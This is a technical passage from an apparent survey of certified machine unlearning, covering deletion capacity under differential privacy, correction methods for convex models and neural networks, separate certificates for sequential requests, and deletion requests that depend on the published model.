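Even exact retraining has a limited capacity. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the average of fair coin flips, where the best answer is ½ and the loss is the squared error. With 1,000 flips, half of them heads, deleting 100 heads moves the average to 0.444. The excess error passes 0.01 once more than 166 heads are deleted. No method can avoid this, because the remaining data no longer represent the population.

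A private model that nobody changes is immune to this problem, since its accuracy does not depend on who leaves. Its limit comes from the noise. Huang and Canonne prove that for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima to get stuck in) whose slope is bounded, the capacity is of order

$$m \approx \frac{n\varepsilon\tau}{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}},$$

where d is the number of parameters. Here ε and δ are the privacy parameters for the whole group of m, so they are also the α and β of the deletion guarantee.

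With a million records, ε = 1, τ = 0.1, 10,000 parameters and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula allows about 270 deletions, or 0.027% of the data, if the unknown constant is 1. With a hundred times as many parameters, it allows only 27, unless the number of records also grows tenfold. With ten billion parameters and the same million records, it gives less than one. The formula does not strictly apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but it gives little reason to expect that large ones could be left unchanged after many deletions.

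For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at some minimum rate, √τ replaces τ and the same numbers give about 850. Requiring δ = 0 is much more restrictive. Huang and Canonne's upper limit is then of order nετ/d, or about 10 records here, while the capacity they prove achievable is of order nετ²/d, or about 1.

### Where the limit comes from

The proof that this capacity is achievable starts from a noisy training method by Feldman, Koren and Talwar. It satisfies (r²/2)-zCDP, with an excess error of order

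$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{rn}.$$

For groups of m records, the k²ρ rule raises the privacy parameter to m²r²/2. In (ε, δ) form, this gives an ε of order mr√log(1/δ), so the company can reach its target by setting r to ε/(m√log(1/δ)). The second error term then becomes m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), and setting it equal to τ and solving for m gives the formula.

The error from noise grows in proportion to the number of deletions the company plans for. In the worked example, it is 0.0004 for one deletion and 0.1 for 270. With the ordinary group rule, the company would need a starting δ several hundred times smaller, and the capacity would fall from about 270 to about 225. Sekhari and colleagues used that rule, so their earlier bound was weaker by logarithmic factors.

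Huang and Canonne construct a hard case to show that no private method can do better. Each record is a list of d numbers, each equal to either 1/√d or -1/√d, and the best model is the direction in which the average record points. A private algorithm that found this direction accurately could also be used to estimate the average of each of the d numbers accurately. Steinke and Ullman had already proved that estimating d averages privately requires at least about √(d log(1/δ))/(ετ) records.

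That result covers privacy for one record at a time, but copying records extends it to groups. Suppose an algorithm that is private for groups of m runs on n/m distinct records, each copied m times, so that its input has n entries. Changing one distinct record changes m of those entries, which the group guarantee covers, so the whole procedure is private in the ordinary sense for a dataset of n/m records. Copying every record equally often leaves the average unchanged, so the known limit applies with n/m in place of n, and rearranging it gives the same formula as before. This argument depends on the loss being linear, and Huang and Canonne note that no such converse to group privacy holds in general.

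Huang and Canonne state the upper limit for every procedure that stores nothing besides the model, but their proof only bounds algorithms that are private for groups of m records. A procedure that reads the deleted records need not be private. In principle, a company could hide its whole dataset in the last decimal places of the parameters, and a deletion procedure could then decode the data and retrain exactly, with no separate storage. The proven limit therefore applies to procedures that ignore which records they delete. In their abstract, Huang and Canonne do restrict the claim to algorithms based on differential privacy.

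### What stored information buys

Sekhari and colleagues show that a company can delete many more records if it looks at the request and keeps some information about the training data. For convex losses whose second derivatives also change smoothly, their capacity is of order

$$\frac{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{(d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}}$$

at a fixed error level. With ε = 1, this exceeds the private model's rate by a factor of (d log(1/δ))^(1/4), which is about 19 for the numbers in the worked example. The constants in the two results may differ, so the factor is only a rough guide, but the trend is clear. Making the model 16 times larger cuts the private model's capacity to a quarter and theirs only to a half.

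The gain comes from needing less noise. A private model needs enough noise to hide the full effect of m records, which is of order m/n. Sekhari and colleagues first correct the model for the deleted records, which leaves an error of order m²/n², so they only need enough noise to hide that error. For 270 records in a million, m/n is about 0.0003 and m²/n² is about 0.00000007.

In return, the company has to store a matrix of second derivatives with d² entries. For 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes. For a million parameters, it is about 4 terabytes. The matrix's size doesn't depend on the number of records. The company can discard the training data because the person who requests deletion supplies the record again. But the matrix is computed from everyone's data and has no privacy protection of its own, so Huang and Canonne rule out storing it. Sekhari and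 colleagues leave open whether higher capacities are possible.

### Requests that arrive one after another

Huang and Canonne's chaining theorem for successive deletions gives the same formulas as group privacy because its proof sums the same geometric series, with each step covering one deletion request instead of one record.

The requests must not overlap, and together they must not contain more records than the procedure can handle. The proof also relies on laziness, Huang and Canonne's name for the condition that an empty request leaves the model unchanged. Without it, the next step in the proof would not start from the model at which the previous step ended.

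A company that leaves its model alone meets these conditions but doesn't need the theorem. The published model is still A(D) after any number of requests, so only the total number of deleted records matters. Suppose the company trained with enough noise to cover the deletion of any 100 records with α = 1. After ten requests for ten records each, α is still 1, whereas the chaining theorem would give 10. The theorem is useful only for procedures that change the model at each request.

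Both results assume that the forget set does not depend on the published model. If people choose their deletion requests after seeing the model, the company needs a further argument to show that the guarantee holds.

### Objections to paying in advance

The most common objection to private training is that it reduces the model's accuracy before anyone has requested a deletion. Benarroch and colleagues' method instead adds noise only when a request arrives, so a model that never receives one loses no accuracy. In their experiments, their method was also more accurate than private training for most of the records they tested, at strict settings of ε.

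In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) raise a related complaint about private training in networks where participants pass a model around without a central server. They accept that a private model can serve as its own proof of deletion. But private training typically adds noise at every step, even though a deletion concerns only one participant's data, and the noise has to grow with the number of records deleted. They propose adding noise only when the model visits the participant whose data are being deleted.

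How much accuracy private training loses depends partly on the privacy analysis. Benarroch and colleagues work out an example with a linear model, 38,400 records and 800 noisy training steps. Adding up the privacy loss from all the steps gives an ε of about 14 for one record. A sharper analysis gives 1.64 for the same training, because the company publishes only the final model and each step shrinks the influence of earlier ones. The shrinking is unusually strong here because the training heavily penalizes large parameters, so the sharper analysis may help less with other models.

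Differential privacy is unworkable for some tasks under any analysis. Cohen and colleagues give as examples an exact sum and a public bulletin board where people can post messages and later remove them. Neither can be differentially private, although deleting from either is trivial.

Huang and Canonne reply that the algorithm does not do nothing, because it already took on the burden of privacy during training. Deletion is then an "unlearning bonus" for those who want privacy anyway, and they say they don't mean to discourage other methods where privacy is not required. This answers the objection well for a hospital that would not publish a model of its patients without privacy protection, but concedes it for a company whose only obligation is to delete.

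The company also has to guess the number of deletions before training. If it plans for 2,700 and receives 50, the noise adds about ten times as much error as it would have under a plan for 270. The plan has to count records rather than people, so a patient with 30 hospital visits may use up 30 deletions.

If a company guesses too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. A company that trained with Gaussian noise to cover 270 records with α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁶ still has α of about 2 after 540 deletions, with the same β. It could also retrain once every 270 deletions instead of after each one, but it would then have to keep the remaining training data. Ullah and colleagues use group privacy in a similar way, to trade accuracy against running time.

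Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection is that when someone asks a company to remove their influence from a model, the company keeps using exactly the same model. Cohen and colleagues describe a data holder that publishes one private result and then "simply ignores all deletion requests".

The argument for leaving the model alone is that it is already close to what retraining without the record would have produced, so there is hardly any influence to remove. In contrast, when a company ignores some requests for an ordinary model, the record may have had a large effect. Private training also gives people who never make a request the same protection as those who do.

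The strength of that defence depends on the parameters. If a company trains with ε = 8 per record and ten people leave, group privacy gives α = 80, which is no evidence of deletion. The legal position is also uncertain. A small, published ε might help a company argue that its model no longer contains personal data, but these theorems don't settle the question.

### Which records, and not only how many

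Group privacy depends only on the number of deleted records, but some records influence a model far more than others. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing theory can distinguish an easy forget set from a hard one of the same size.

They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and calculated a privacy loss for each image. This loss is the sum of how strongly the image influenced the parameters throughout training, and it bounds how far the model's distribution would move if that image were missing. They ranked the images by privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, from the lowest losses to the highest. They then continued training on the remaining images and measured how long the model took to come within 5% of a retrained one on tests such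 as accuracy on the forgotten images.

Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn. The pattern also held for a different network design and for photographs of house numbers. But the group bounds that Sepahvand and colleagues calculated for the five sets were identical. They conclude that the theory for groups is not yet tight enough to capture what happens in practice.

The plain kε rule could not have separated the five sets, since they all had the same k. Sepahvand and colleagues tested a more refined bound that takes the actual data into account, so its failure is more informative. The individual losses are good for ranking records, but they don't prove that a deletion succeeded either. Ordinary training adds no deliberate noise, so the researchers had to assume a small amount to calculate them. The ranking was also less useful for forget sets of 10,000 images, whose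 average losses were closer together.

Benarroch and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for each record that reflects such differences. They trained a linear model on 38,400 image patches to estimate depth from indoor photographs, then calculated how much noise deleting each patch required. A single noise level that covers every patch was 11 times the level needed for the median patch, and at least twice the level needed for 98.9% of patches.

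Their method also handles groups more precisely than group privacy does. At each training step, it measures the combined effect of the whole forget set, so two records that push the model in opposite directions partly cancel out. Group privacy would count each record's effect at the worst-case size. If the company didn't anticipate a particular group, it can add up the bounds for the individual records. The sum is still a valid bound but may require more noise. When training involves no randomness, the company needs to store only one number per record to do this.

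Benarroch and colleagues also show that the company can limit what the amount of noise reveals about the deleted record by rounding that amount up to one of a few fixed levels. In their experiment, seven levels would reveal less than three bits about the request and at most double the noise. Hiding the level completely would push the company back towards using the worst-case amount of noise for every request.

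These bounds do not justify leaving the model alone, because the method still runs extra training steps with fresh noise after each request. The proofs cover only convex losses when training is deterministic, and only one type of linear model when it is random. Benarroch and colleagues say the main obstacle for deep networks is controlling how a single record's influence develops during training.

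## Correcting the model and adding fresh noise

A company that expects few deletions may not want to make every model less accurate in advance. It can train as usual and wait for a deletion request before moving the model towards the one that retraining would have produced, ideally with a small fraction of the computation. It then adds random noise to hide the remaining gap. The company draws this noise after the request arrives, so nobody can choose a request based on it. Most of these methods compare the result with retraining followed by a deletion that removes no data, so both runs end with the same kind of noise.

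### How much noise hides the gap

Suppose the company can prove that the straight-line distance between the parameters of the corrected model and those of the retrained model is at most 0.001. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. Deletion then gives a Gaussian distribution of possible models centred on the corrected one, and the reference run gives a distribution of the same shape centred on the retrained one. Only the noise along the line between the two centres affects how well anyone can tell the distributions apart, so the problem reduces to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are at most 0.001 apart.

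The standard formula, which *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* uses for its simplest baseline, is

$$\sigma = \text{gap}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\beta)}}{\alpha}.$$

For α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.84 times the gap, or about 0.005 per parameter, so the two centres are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. One density exceeds e times the other only for models more than 4.7 standard deviations out on one side, where the noise lands about once in a million draws. This is rarer than β allows, so the formula gives a somewhat larger σ than necessary. An exact calculation gives about 0.0037.

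Halving the gap halves the noise. Even reducing β to 10⁻¹⁰ would raise σ only to about 0.007. The damage the noise does depends on the number of parameters, d, although d does not appear in the formula. The noise moves the model by about σ√d, which is 0.48 for 10,000 parameters and 4.8 for a million. Even in the smaller model, this is nearly 500 times the gap that the noise is meant to hide. The method therefore works only if the company can make the gap very small and prove that it has done so.

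### Newton steps and gradient steps

Guo and colleagues called their version certified removal and developed it for linear classifiers with a penalty on large parameters. When training ends, the slopes that all the records and the penalty contribute to the loss cancel out. Removing a record upsets this balance. A single Newton step estimates where the new balance lies:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

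Here w* is the trained model, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope, including its share of the penalty, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss. H measures how quickly the slope changes with the parameters. If the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step produces the retrained model exactly and needs no noise.

In logistic regression, the curvature changes between the original model and the retrained one, so the step lands slightly off the retrained model. If every record has length at most 1, the slope that remains after the step is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the corrected model is therefore within about 0.000001 of the retrained one. Without the step, the same reasoning gives a bound of 0.0002, so the correction reduces the gap that noise has to cover by a factor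 of about 200.

Guo and colleagues add noise before training, as a random term in the loss that hides the direction of the leftover slope. Every model therefore loses some accuracy before any deletion, but the noise only has to hide the small error of a correction, not the full effect of a record. The worst-case leftover slope grows in proportion to the number of removals, and the random term can hide only a fixed total. Once the worst case exceeds that total, the company has to retrain. Sekhari and colleagues later moved the noise to the end of the deletion procedure.

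A Newton step takes a lot of computation for a large model, because inverting H requires on the order of d³ operations. It also assumes that training reached the exact minimum of the loss. If training stopped earlier, the resulting error carries over to any certificate based on the step and can make the certificate worthless, as Benarroch and colleagues point out in their work on individual records.

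Descent-to-Delete, the algorithm of Neel and colleagues, uses ordinary gradient steps instead. The company starts from its current model, takes a set number of steps on the remaining data, adds Gaussian noise to the result, and publishes it. When the loss is smooth and strongly convex, each step shrinks the distance to the best model for the remaining data by at least a fixed factor. If each step leaves 96% of the distance, a hundred steps leave less than 2%. The company can make the distance as small as it likes by taking more steps, without storing or inverting a matrix.

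### What a correction costs

In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out how many records this approach can delete. They state the guarantee as a limit on the Rényi divergence, with a parameter that corresponds to the ρ of zCDP. For strongly convex losses with bounded slope, they prove a deletion capacity of order n√τ, where τ is the permitted excess error. With a million records and τ = 0.1, that is about 316,000 deletions if the unknown constant is 1. The corresponding figure for a private model with 10,000 parameters was about 850. Known limits on estimating an average from corrupted data imply that no method can improve on n√τ by more than a constant factor. The capacity therefore does not have to fall as models grow, a question Sekhari and colleagues had left open.

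The capacity doesn't depend on d because the company can make up for a larger model with more computing time. More parameters mean more total noise, so the company has to reach a smaller gap first. Each step shrinks the gap by a constant factor, so the extra time grows only with the logarithm of d. Deleting k records takes time of order

$$nd\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{d}{\tau\rho}\Big(\frac{Rk}{n}\Big)^2\right),$$

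where R is the largest slope that one record can contribute. Take d = 10,000, R = 1 and ρ = 0.02, which gives roughly α = 1 at β = 10⁻⁵. If training starts at distance 1 from its goal and the constants are equal, deleting 1,000 of the million records takes about 12% as long as training, and deleting 100,000 takes about 70%. The saving is large for small requests and modest for very large ones.

The bound on the slope matters because without it, as in ordinary least-squares regression, a single extreme record can shift the model arbitrarily far, and correcting for that record may take longer than retraining. Marchant and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant records that slow certified unlearning.

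Allouah and colleagues change the training so that each step discards the largest and smallest contributions to the slope, separately for each parameter, and averages the rest. The time for unlearning then no longer depends on how extreme the deleted records are. In a simulated regression with 1,000 records, the method without trimming could take ten times as many steps to unlearn. But the company has to decide before training how many deletions to allow for, and trimming also weakens the influence of unusual records that nobody wants to delete, which could easily include the record of a hospital's only patient with a rare disease.

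Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, return to Newton steps and take several of them, so the original and retrained models no longer have to be close together. With the usual squared penalty of strength μ, they bound the distance between the two models by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\,\pi,$$

where γ is the fraction of the data to be deleted and π measures how badly the retrained model fits the deleted records. If it fits them well, they had little separate influence and the correction is easy.

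Their proofs also imply that making the final gap ten times smaller takes at most about five more Newton steps. With gradient steps, the bound is about five times the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, or roughly 235 more steps if that ratio is 50. Progress may be slower during the first Newton steps, by an amount that grows with the square root of γ/μ times the original model's misfit on the deleted records.

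They also shape the noise to the data, adding less in directions where the remaining records vary a lot, because a small change to the model in those directions would alter many predictions. The paper has no experiments, and its results cover linear models such as logistic regression. A Newton step also takes far more computation than a gradient step, so fewer steps may not take less time. Part of the advantage comes from measuring distance differently for the two methods. Under the measure used for Newton steps, an ordinary penalty counts as weaker when the data are larger, so the size of the data still has some effect.

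### Neural networks

The proofs for gradient steps rely on a single best model that every run approaches. A neural network's loss is not convex, so two runs that start close together can drift apart.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* gets around this by limiting how far apart the runs can be. The company first shrinks the trained model, if necessary, so that its parameters have a total length of at most C₀. Any two starting models are then at most 2C₀ apart. It continues training on the remaining data, but caps the length of each gradient at C₁ and adds fresh noise at every step. The cap limits how far each step can drive two runs apart, and each round of noise hides part of the gap. With T steps and learning rate η, the noise needed per step is

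$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\eta T)^2.$$

More steps spread the initial gap over more rounds of noise but also give the runs more time to diverge, so the best number of steps is C₀/(ηC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁵, that is 200 steps with a σ of about 29, compared with a σ of about 194 if all the noise is added at once. Both are far larger than the parameters, since 20,000 parameters with a total length of 20 have a typical size of 0.14. Pulling the parameters strongly towards zero at each step reduces the required noise further.

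The experiments used such a pull with the same limits on a network of about 20,000 parameters, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. After a request to delete a random 10% of the data, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps. The company can then train the model normally on the remaining data, which does not weaken the guarantee because it is only further computation. With this training, the model overtook one retrained from scratch within about one pass through the data, so some useful information had evidently survived the noise.

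| Data and model | Target accuracy | Passes with noisy fine-tuning | Passes with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 40% | 10 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 50% | 23 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, new layers on a public pretrained network | 85% | 9 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-100, new layers on a public pretrained network | 60% | 32 | 34 |

All four results are for α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁵. The savings are large only at accuracies too low for a product, and fall to about 6% on CIFAR-100. Private training did much worse there, never exceeding 20% accuracy in 50 passes even with α relaxed to 50, because group privacy requires so much noise for a large forget set.

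With a larger network, the accuracy may not recover. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary training.

They also argue that the savings are limited because the proof covers any two starting models within the length limit, one of which could be an untrained network with random parameters. With α = 1, if unlearning from the trained model gives a poor result only 1% of the time, starting from the random one can do so at most about 2.7% of the time. An unlearning procedure that was both quick and reliably accurate would therefore also be a quick way to train from scratch. The company would already retrain by the fastest method it had, so a guarantee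 this broad leaves little room for savings.

They avoid this problem by comparing only the models that training actually produces with and without the forget set, which are usually much closer together than 2C₀. They estimate this distance by training ten pairs of models with the same random choices, removing data from one model's training set in each pair. They also divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. The noise per parameter stays the same, but with ten blocks each step disturbs only a tenth of the model, so ordinary gradient updates are more likely to repair the damage.

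Deleting one of CIFAR-10's ten classes produced a model with 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. The experiment used β = 10⁻⁵, but no α is stated alongside this result. The certificate also holds only if the estimated distance is right. Ten training pairs provide little information about the most unusual forget set, which the (α, β) guarantee is also supposed to cover. If the estimate later proves too low, the company can recalculate the guarantee for the same model without repeating the deletion, but the new α may be much larger.

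### Why long sequences cost more

After a series of requests, the usual reference is a model retrained on all the remaining data. Once a hundred people have left, the reference is trained without any of their data, so the certificate has to cover all hundred deletions. The reference's training data differs more from the original data with every request. A company that keeps no secret state also has to start each correction from its last published model, which contains the noise and errors of earlier deletions.

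In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) measured how many steps unlearning takes on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. They deleted 50 records one at a time, with α = 0.5, and counted a full retraining as 610 steps, enough to satisfy the conditions of Descent-to-Delete's proof. Descent-to-Delete needed 339 steps for the first request and 344 for the fiftieth. The number rises because the proof has to allow for an unusually large noise draw at any of the requests so far, and at least one such draw becomes more likely as requests accumulate.

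Langevin Unlearning, which Chien and colleagues published in 2024, came to need far more computation. It adds noise at every step of both training and deletion. To certify a new request, its proof links the current model to the previous retrained model, and the previous retrained model to the new one. Each link doubles the order of the Rényi divergence the proof must control, and corrective steps reduce high-order divergences slowly. The first two requests took one step each, but the number then grew by 474 with every request. From the third request on, each took more steps than a full retraining, and the fiftieth took 24,681.

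Benarroch and colleagues write that under the usual reference, noise or computing time "necessarily grow" with the number of requests. Judging by their own figures, this seems too strong as a practical objection to Descent-to-Delete, which needed only five more steps after 50 requests. Its main problem is that every request, including the first, takes a lot of computation.

### A separate comparison for each request

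Their alternative is to give each group that leaves a comparison of its own. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the groups of records in the order in which they leave, and let θ_r be the model after request r. The reference for request r, written θ_r^⟨r⟩, is the model that the same training and deletion procedures would have produced if only G_r had never been in the data. The earlier groups are still present during training, and the company deletes them one by one as it did in reality. The requirement is

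$$\Pr[\theta_r\in E]\le e^{\alpha_r}\Pr[\theta_r^{\langle r\rangle}\in E]+\beta_r$$

for every event E, together with the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Each request can have its own α and β.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla leave a hospital's dataset in that order. Carla's reference comes from a run that never included her records but trained on Anna's and Ben's, then deleted Anna's and then Ben's. The reference may still carry small traces of Anna's and Ben's records, but their own certificates limit how large these traces can be.

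The argument for separate references is that people who leave independently should get equal treatment. If a company trains privately and leaves the model unchanged, the usual reference still gives the first person to leave a strong guarantee and the hundredth a weak one. With separate references, both get the same guarantee. Sekhari and colleagues' reference for a single request is the special case r = 1. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan had proposed in 2020 that a data collector should end up in the state it would have reached if the person had never taken part.

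The definition and its guarantees rest on five assumptions about how the company and the people who leave behave.

| Assumption | What it requires | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Public procedures | The company fixes its methods without looking at the data. They may depend only on the number of requests and their sizes and levels of α and β. | Otherwise the settings themselves could reveal deleted records. |
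| Non-adaptive requests | Nobody chooses a request in response to a published model. | Later requests then stay the same in both runs. |
| No secret state | Between requests, the company keeps only the current model, the remaining data and public information. | Old gradients or saved models could bring deleted data back. |
| Single release | The company withdraws each old model when it publishes a new one. | Comparing two versions can reveal what changed. |
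| Independent requests | The other requests would have been equally likely if G_r had never been in the data, and do not depend on what its records contain. | Otherwise the reference would include requests that nobody would have made. |

Single release is hard to satisfy for a model that people can download, since the company cannot recall their copies.

Each certificate also remains valid as further requests arrive, a property that Benarroch and colleagues call persistence. Once the company has deleted G_r, the real run and its reference contain the same records. Every later deletion is further computation applied in the same way to both, so it cannot make them easier to tell apart. After 100 requests, all 100 certificates therefore hold for the current model at their original strength.

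Their algorithm takes K noisy gradient steps on the remaining data after each request and sets the noise according to the size of the departing group and the α and β it is due. Noise from earlier requests is still partly present in the model, so the new noise only has to make up the difference. For smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that the excess loss on the remaining data after r requests is at most

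$$q^r\,\mathcal{E}_0+\frac{B\,q^2g^2}{1-q}\left(\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{d}{\mu^2}\right).$$

Here K noiseless steps would leave at most a fraction q of the distance to the best model, $\mathcal{E}_0$ bounds the error left after the original training, B depends on the slope and curvature of the loss, and g is the size of the largest group. The strictness of the guarantee determines μ, the number of standard deviations between two bell curves that only just satisfy it. The first term vanishes as requests accumulate and the second does not depend on r, so the error levels off. This happens because each round of corrective steps shrinks the error left by earlier rounds. The bound is loose, and in one experiment it was typically about 80 times the actual error.

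### The handwriting experiment

Benarroch and colleagues tested the algorithm on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labeled by writer. They used 279,306 digits by 2,480 writers, with at most 134 per writer. A network trained on public photographs converted each image into 128 numbers, which they used to train a logistic regression with 1,280 parameters. They then deleted 100 randomly chosen writers one after another, with α = 0.5 and β = 1/279,306.

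| Method | Steps per request | Accuracy before any request | Average over 100 requests | Lowest after any request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 200 | 88.4% | 88.3% (after the last) | – |
| Separate certificates | 5 | 88.4% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| Separate certificates | 15 | 88.4% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| Separate certificates | 51 | 88.4% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Private training, noise set for the largest writer | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
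| Private training, at most 34 digits per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

With 51 steps, or about a quarter of a retraining, the method lost only one percentage point of accuracy. Private training did even worse by comparison when writers left in organizations of up to three, because it has to add enough noise for the largest group before anyone leaves. Its accuracy fell to about 58%, while the new method kept at least 86% with 51 steps.

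The new method's advantage over private training is larger when the guarantee is stricter. At α = 0.25, the new method reached 84.3%, compared with 69.9% for the better version of private training. At α = 1, they reached 88.1% and 87.5%, so a company that accepts this weaker guarantee could train privately and do nothing when deletion requests arrive.

The new method needed far fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete, but its overall advantage is smaller than the difference in steps. For single records, it needed 5 steps per request instead of about 340, with the same accuracy of 88.5%. For whole writers, it reached 87.2% accuracy with 51 steps, while Descent-to-Delete kept 88.5% with up to 349. Descent-to-Delete also certifies that the model resembles one retrained without any of the deleted writers, which the new method does not. However, Descent-to-Delete took more steps than the 200 that are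 enough to retrain this model accurately. The model is so small that retraining takes about five seconds on a laptop, so the experiment compares the methods but doesn't show how much a company with a large model would save.

### When one departure leads to another

The independence assumption fails if one request triggers another. Suppose Ben asks for deletion only because Anna's records were in the data, so he would have stayed in the run without her. Anyone who sees that Ben has left can infer that Anna was there, and no amount of noise in the model can prevent this. The company has to treat their records as one group. A news story that makes many patients leave seems harmless, as long as each would have left whether or not the others' records were there.

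Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens when a company ignores this rule. They trained on 200 writers and created an artificial worst case, a writer whose data was 16 mislabeled copies of one image. An attacker who knew all the other records tried to tell whether the company had trained on this writer's data and then deleted it, or had never had it. The researchers ran each case 1,024 times with α = 1, which limits the separation μ between the two cases to 0.30.

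When the company deleted all 16 records in one request, the attacker achieved a separation of 0.15, within the limit. When the company split the same records among several requests and certified each one separately, the separation rose to 0.36 with two requests, 0.56 with four and 0.91 with eight, about three times the limit. Every request had a valid certificate, but the person whose records were deleted did not have the protection the certificates seemed to provide. The attack found little or nothing for an ordinary writer with 101 records, so the danger is mainly to people whose data are very unusual.

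If related requests arrive at different times, the company can certify them jointly by comparing the model with one trained without any of the related records. This takes more noise. For a long series of equal, related requests, the total noise in the FEMNIST model would eventually be about 1.6 times as large with 51 steps per request, and about 11 times as large with 5. The company also has to know which requests are related, which may be difficult if relatives or colleagues don't say so.

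### What separate certificates leave out

The certificates do not combine into a single guarantee for everyone who has left. A hundred people may each have one with α = 0.5, but none of these certificates limits how much the model can differ from one retrained without all hundred. For example, if a company leaves a privately trained model unchanged, it can give each of the hundred a valid certificate with α = 0.5, while the ordinary group privacy rule guarantees only α = 50 for all of them together. The new definition avoids this weaker guarantee because it no longer covers the group.

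That is reasonable for people who leave independently and care about their own records. It does not help an authority that orders a company to remove everything it collected unlawfully, unless the company handles all those records as one request. It also does not show whether the model still reveals anything about deleted patients as a group.

The requirement that requests be non-adaptive may be harder to meet than the independence requirement. People usually decide whether to request deletion after seeing what a model does, and someone who finds that it reproduces their data has a reason to do so. Neither the certificates nor the claim that they persist applies to such a request.

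## How requests that depend on the published model break the guarantee

Most proofs about unlearning assume that deletion requests are fixed before training begins. The definition of Ginart and colleagues, for example, covers only a record "selected independently of" the trained model. In practice, people often request deletion because of the model. Requests that depend on the model are called adaptive, and they can break even a guarantee of exact deletion.

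### Why people look at the model first

Gupta and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies particular people in a model's training data. Those people then have more reason to ask for deletion than people the attack does not identify.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes two users of language models. Alice tries a new model, finds nothing about herself and makes no request. The company keeps updating the model to delete other people's data, and a few weeks later it reproduces her personal information, so she asks for deletion. Bob tries a model during its public trial, and he also finds nothing and makes no request. The developer then deletes everyone else's records in one batch and releases the final parameters. This version reproduces Bob's data, but unlike Alice, he can no longer do anything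 about it.

The people in these examples are not trying to attack the company. People may also ask for deletion because a model makes correct, high-confidence predictions about them, or because a test suggests that their record was in the training data.

Papers define adaptive requests differently. Cianfarani and Cohen call a list of requests non-adaptive even if people write it after seeing the first model, as long as they ignore later versions. Gupta and colleagues call a list adaptive if it depends on anything published. This stricter definition matters because requests chosen after seeing only the first model can break a guarantee.

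Much of the field still assumes non-adaptive requests. Benarroch and colleagues, whose separate certificates depend on this assumption, say that without it the usual definition for a series of deletions is "no longer well posed". Cianfarani and Cohen, also writing in October 2026, note that non-adaptive definitions "remain popular in the literature".

### The exchange between company and requester

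Gupta and colleagues describe deletion as an exchange in rounds between the company and a requester, a single rule that stands for everybody who might make a request.

1. The company trains a model, or a collection of models, on the dataset D⁰. It publishes something about the result, written ψ⁰, and saves a state s⁰ for later use.
2. The requester looks at everything published so far and at all earlier requests, and chooses the next request.
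3. The company updates its models, publishes a new result and saves its new state. The exchange then returns to step 2.

The published result may be the full set of parameters or only some predictions. A request may delete a record or add one. If Q is the requester's rule, the request in round t is

$$u^t = Q(\psi^0, u^1, \psi^1, \dots, u^{t-1}, \psi^{t-1}).$$

A requester is non-adaptive if Q ignores every ψ, which amounts to fixing the whole list in advance.

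Write Dᵗ for the data that remain after round t. The company satisfies the (α, β, γ) guarantee if, for every dataset, every requester and every round, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests. For every event E,

$$\Pr\big[R(D^{t-1},u^t,s^{t-1})\in E \,\big|\, u^1,\dots,u^t\big] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr\big[A(D^t)\in E\big]+\beta.$$

The vertical bar means "given that people made these requests", and this condition is the main difference from the (α, β) guarantee for a single fixed request. The left side covers only the runs of the exchange in which people made exactly these requests. The right side describes retraining from scratch, with random choices that are independent of the requests.

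A toy example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose training gives model P or model Q with equal probability, regardless of the data. The company publishes the model and never changes it. The requester asks to delete Anna's record if the model is P and Ben's if it is Q. Over all runs, the final model is equally likely to be P or Q, just as it would be after retraining. But in the runs where the requester asks to delete Anna's record, the model is always P. Retraining without her record would give P half the time, so α must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69, if β is zero.

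The comparison has to hold the deletion requests fixed because they determine which data the reference model is retrained on. An observer may also know who made the requests and can use this when judging whether the company retrained.

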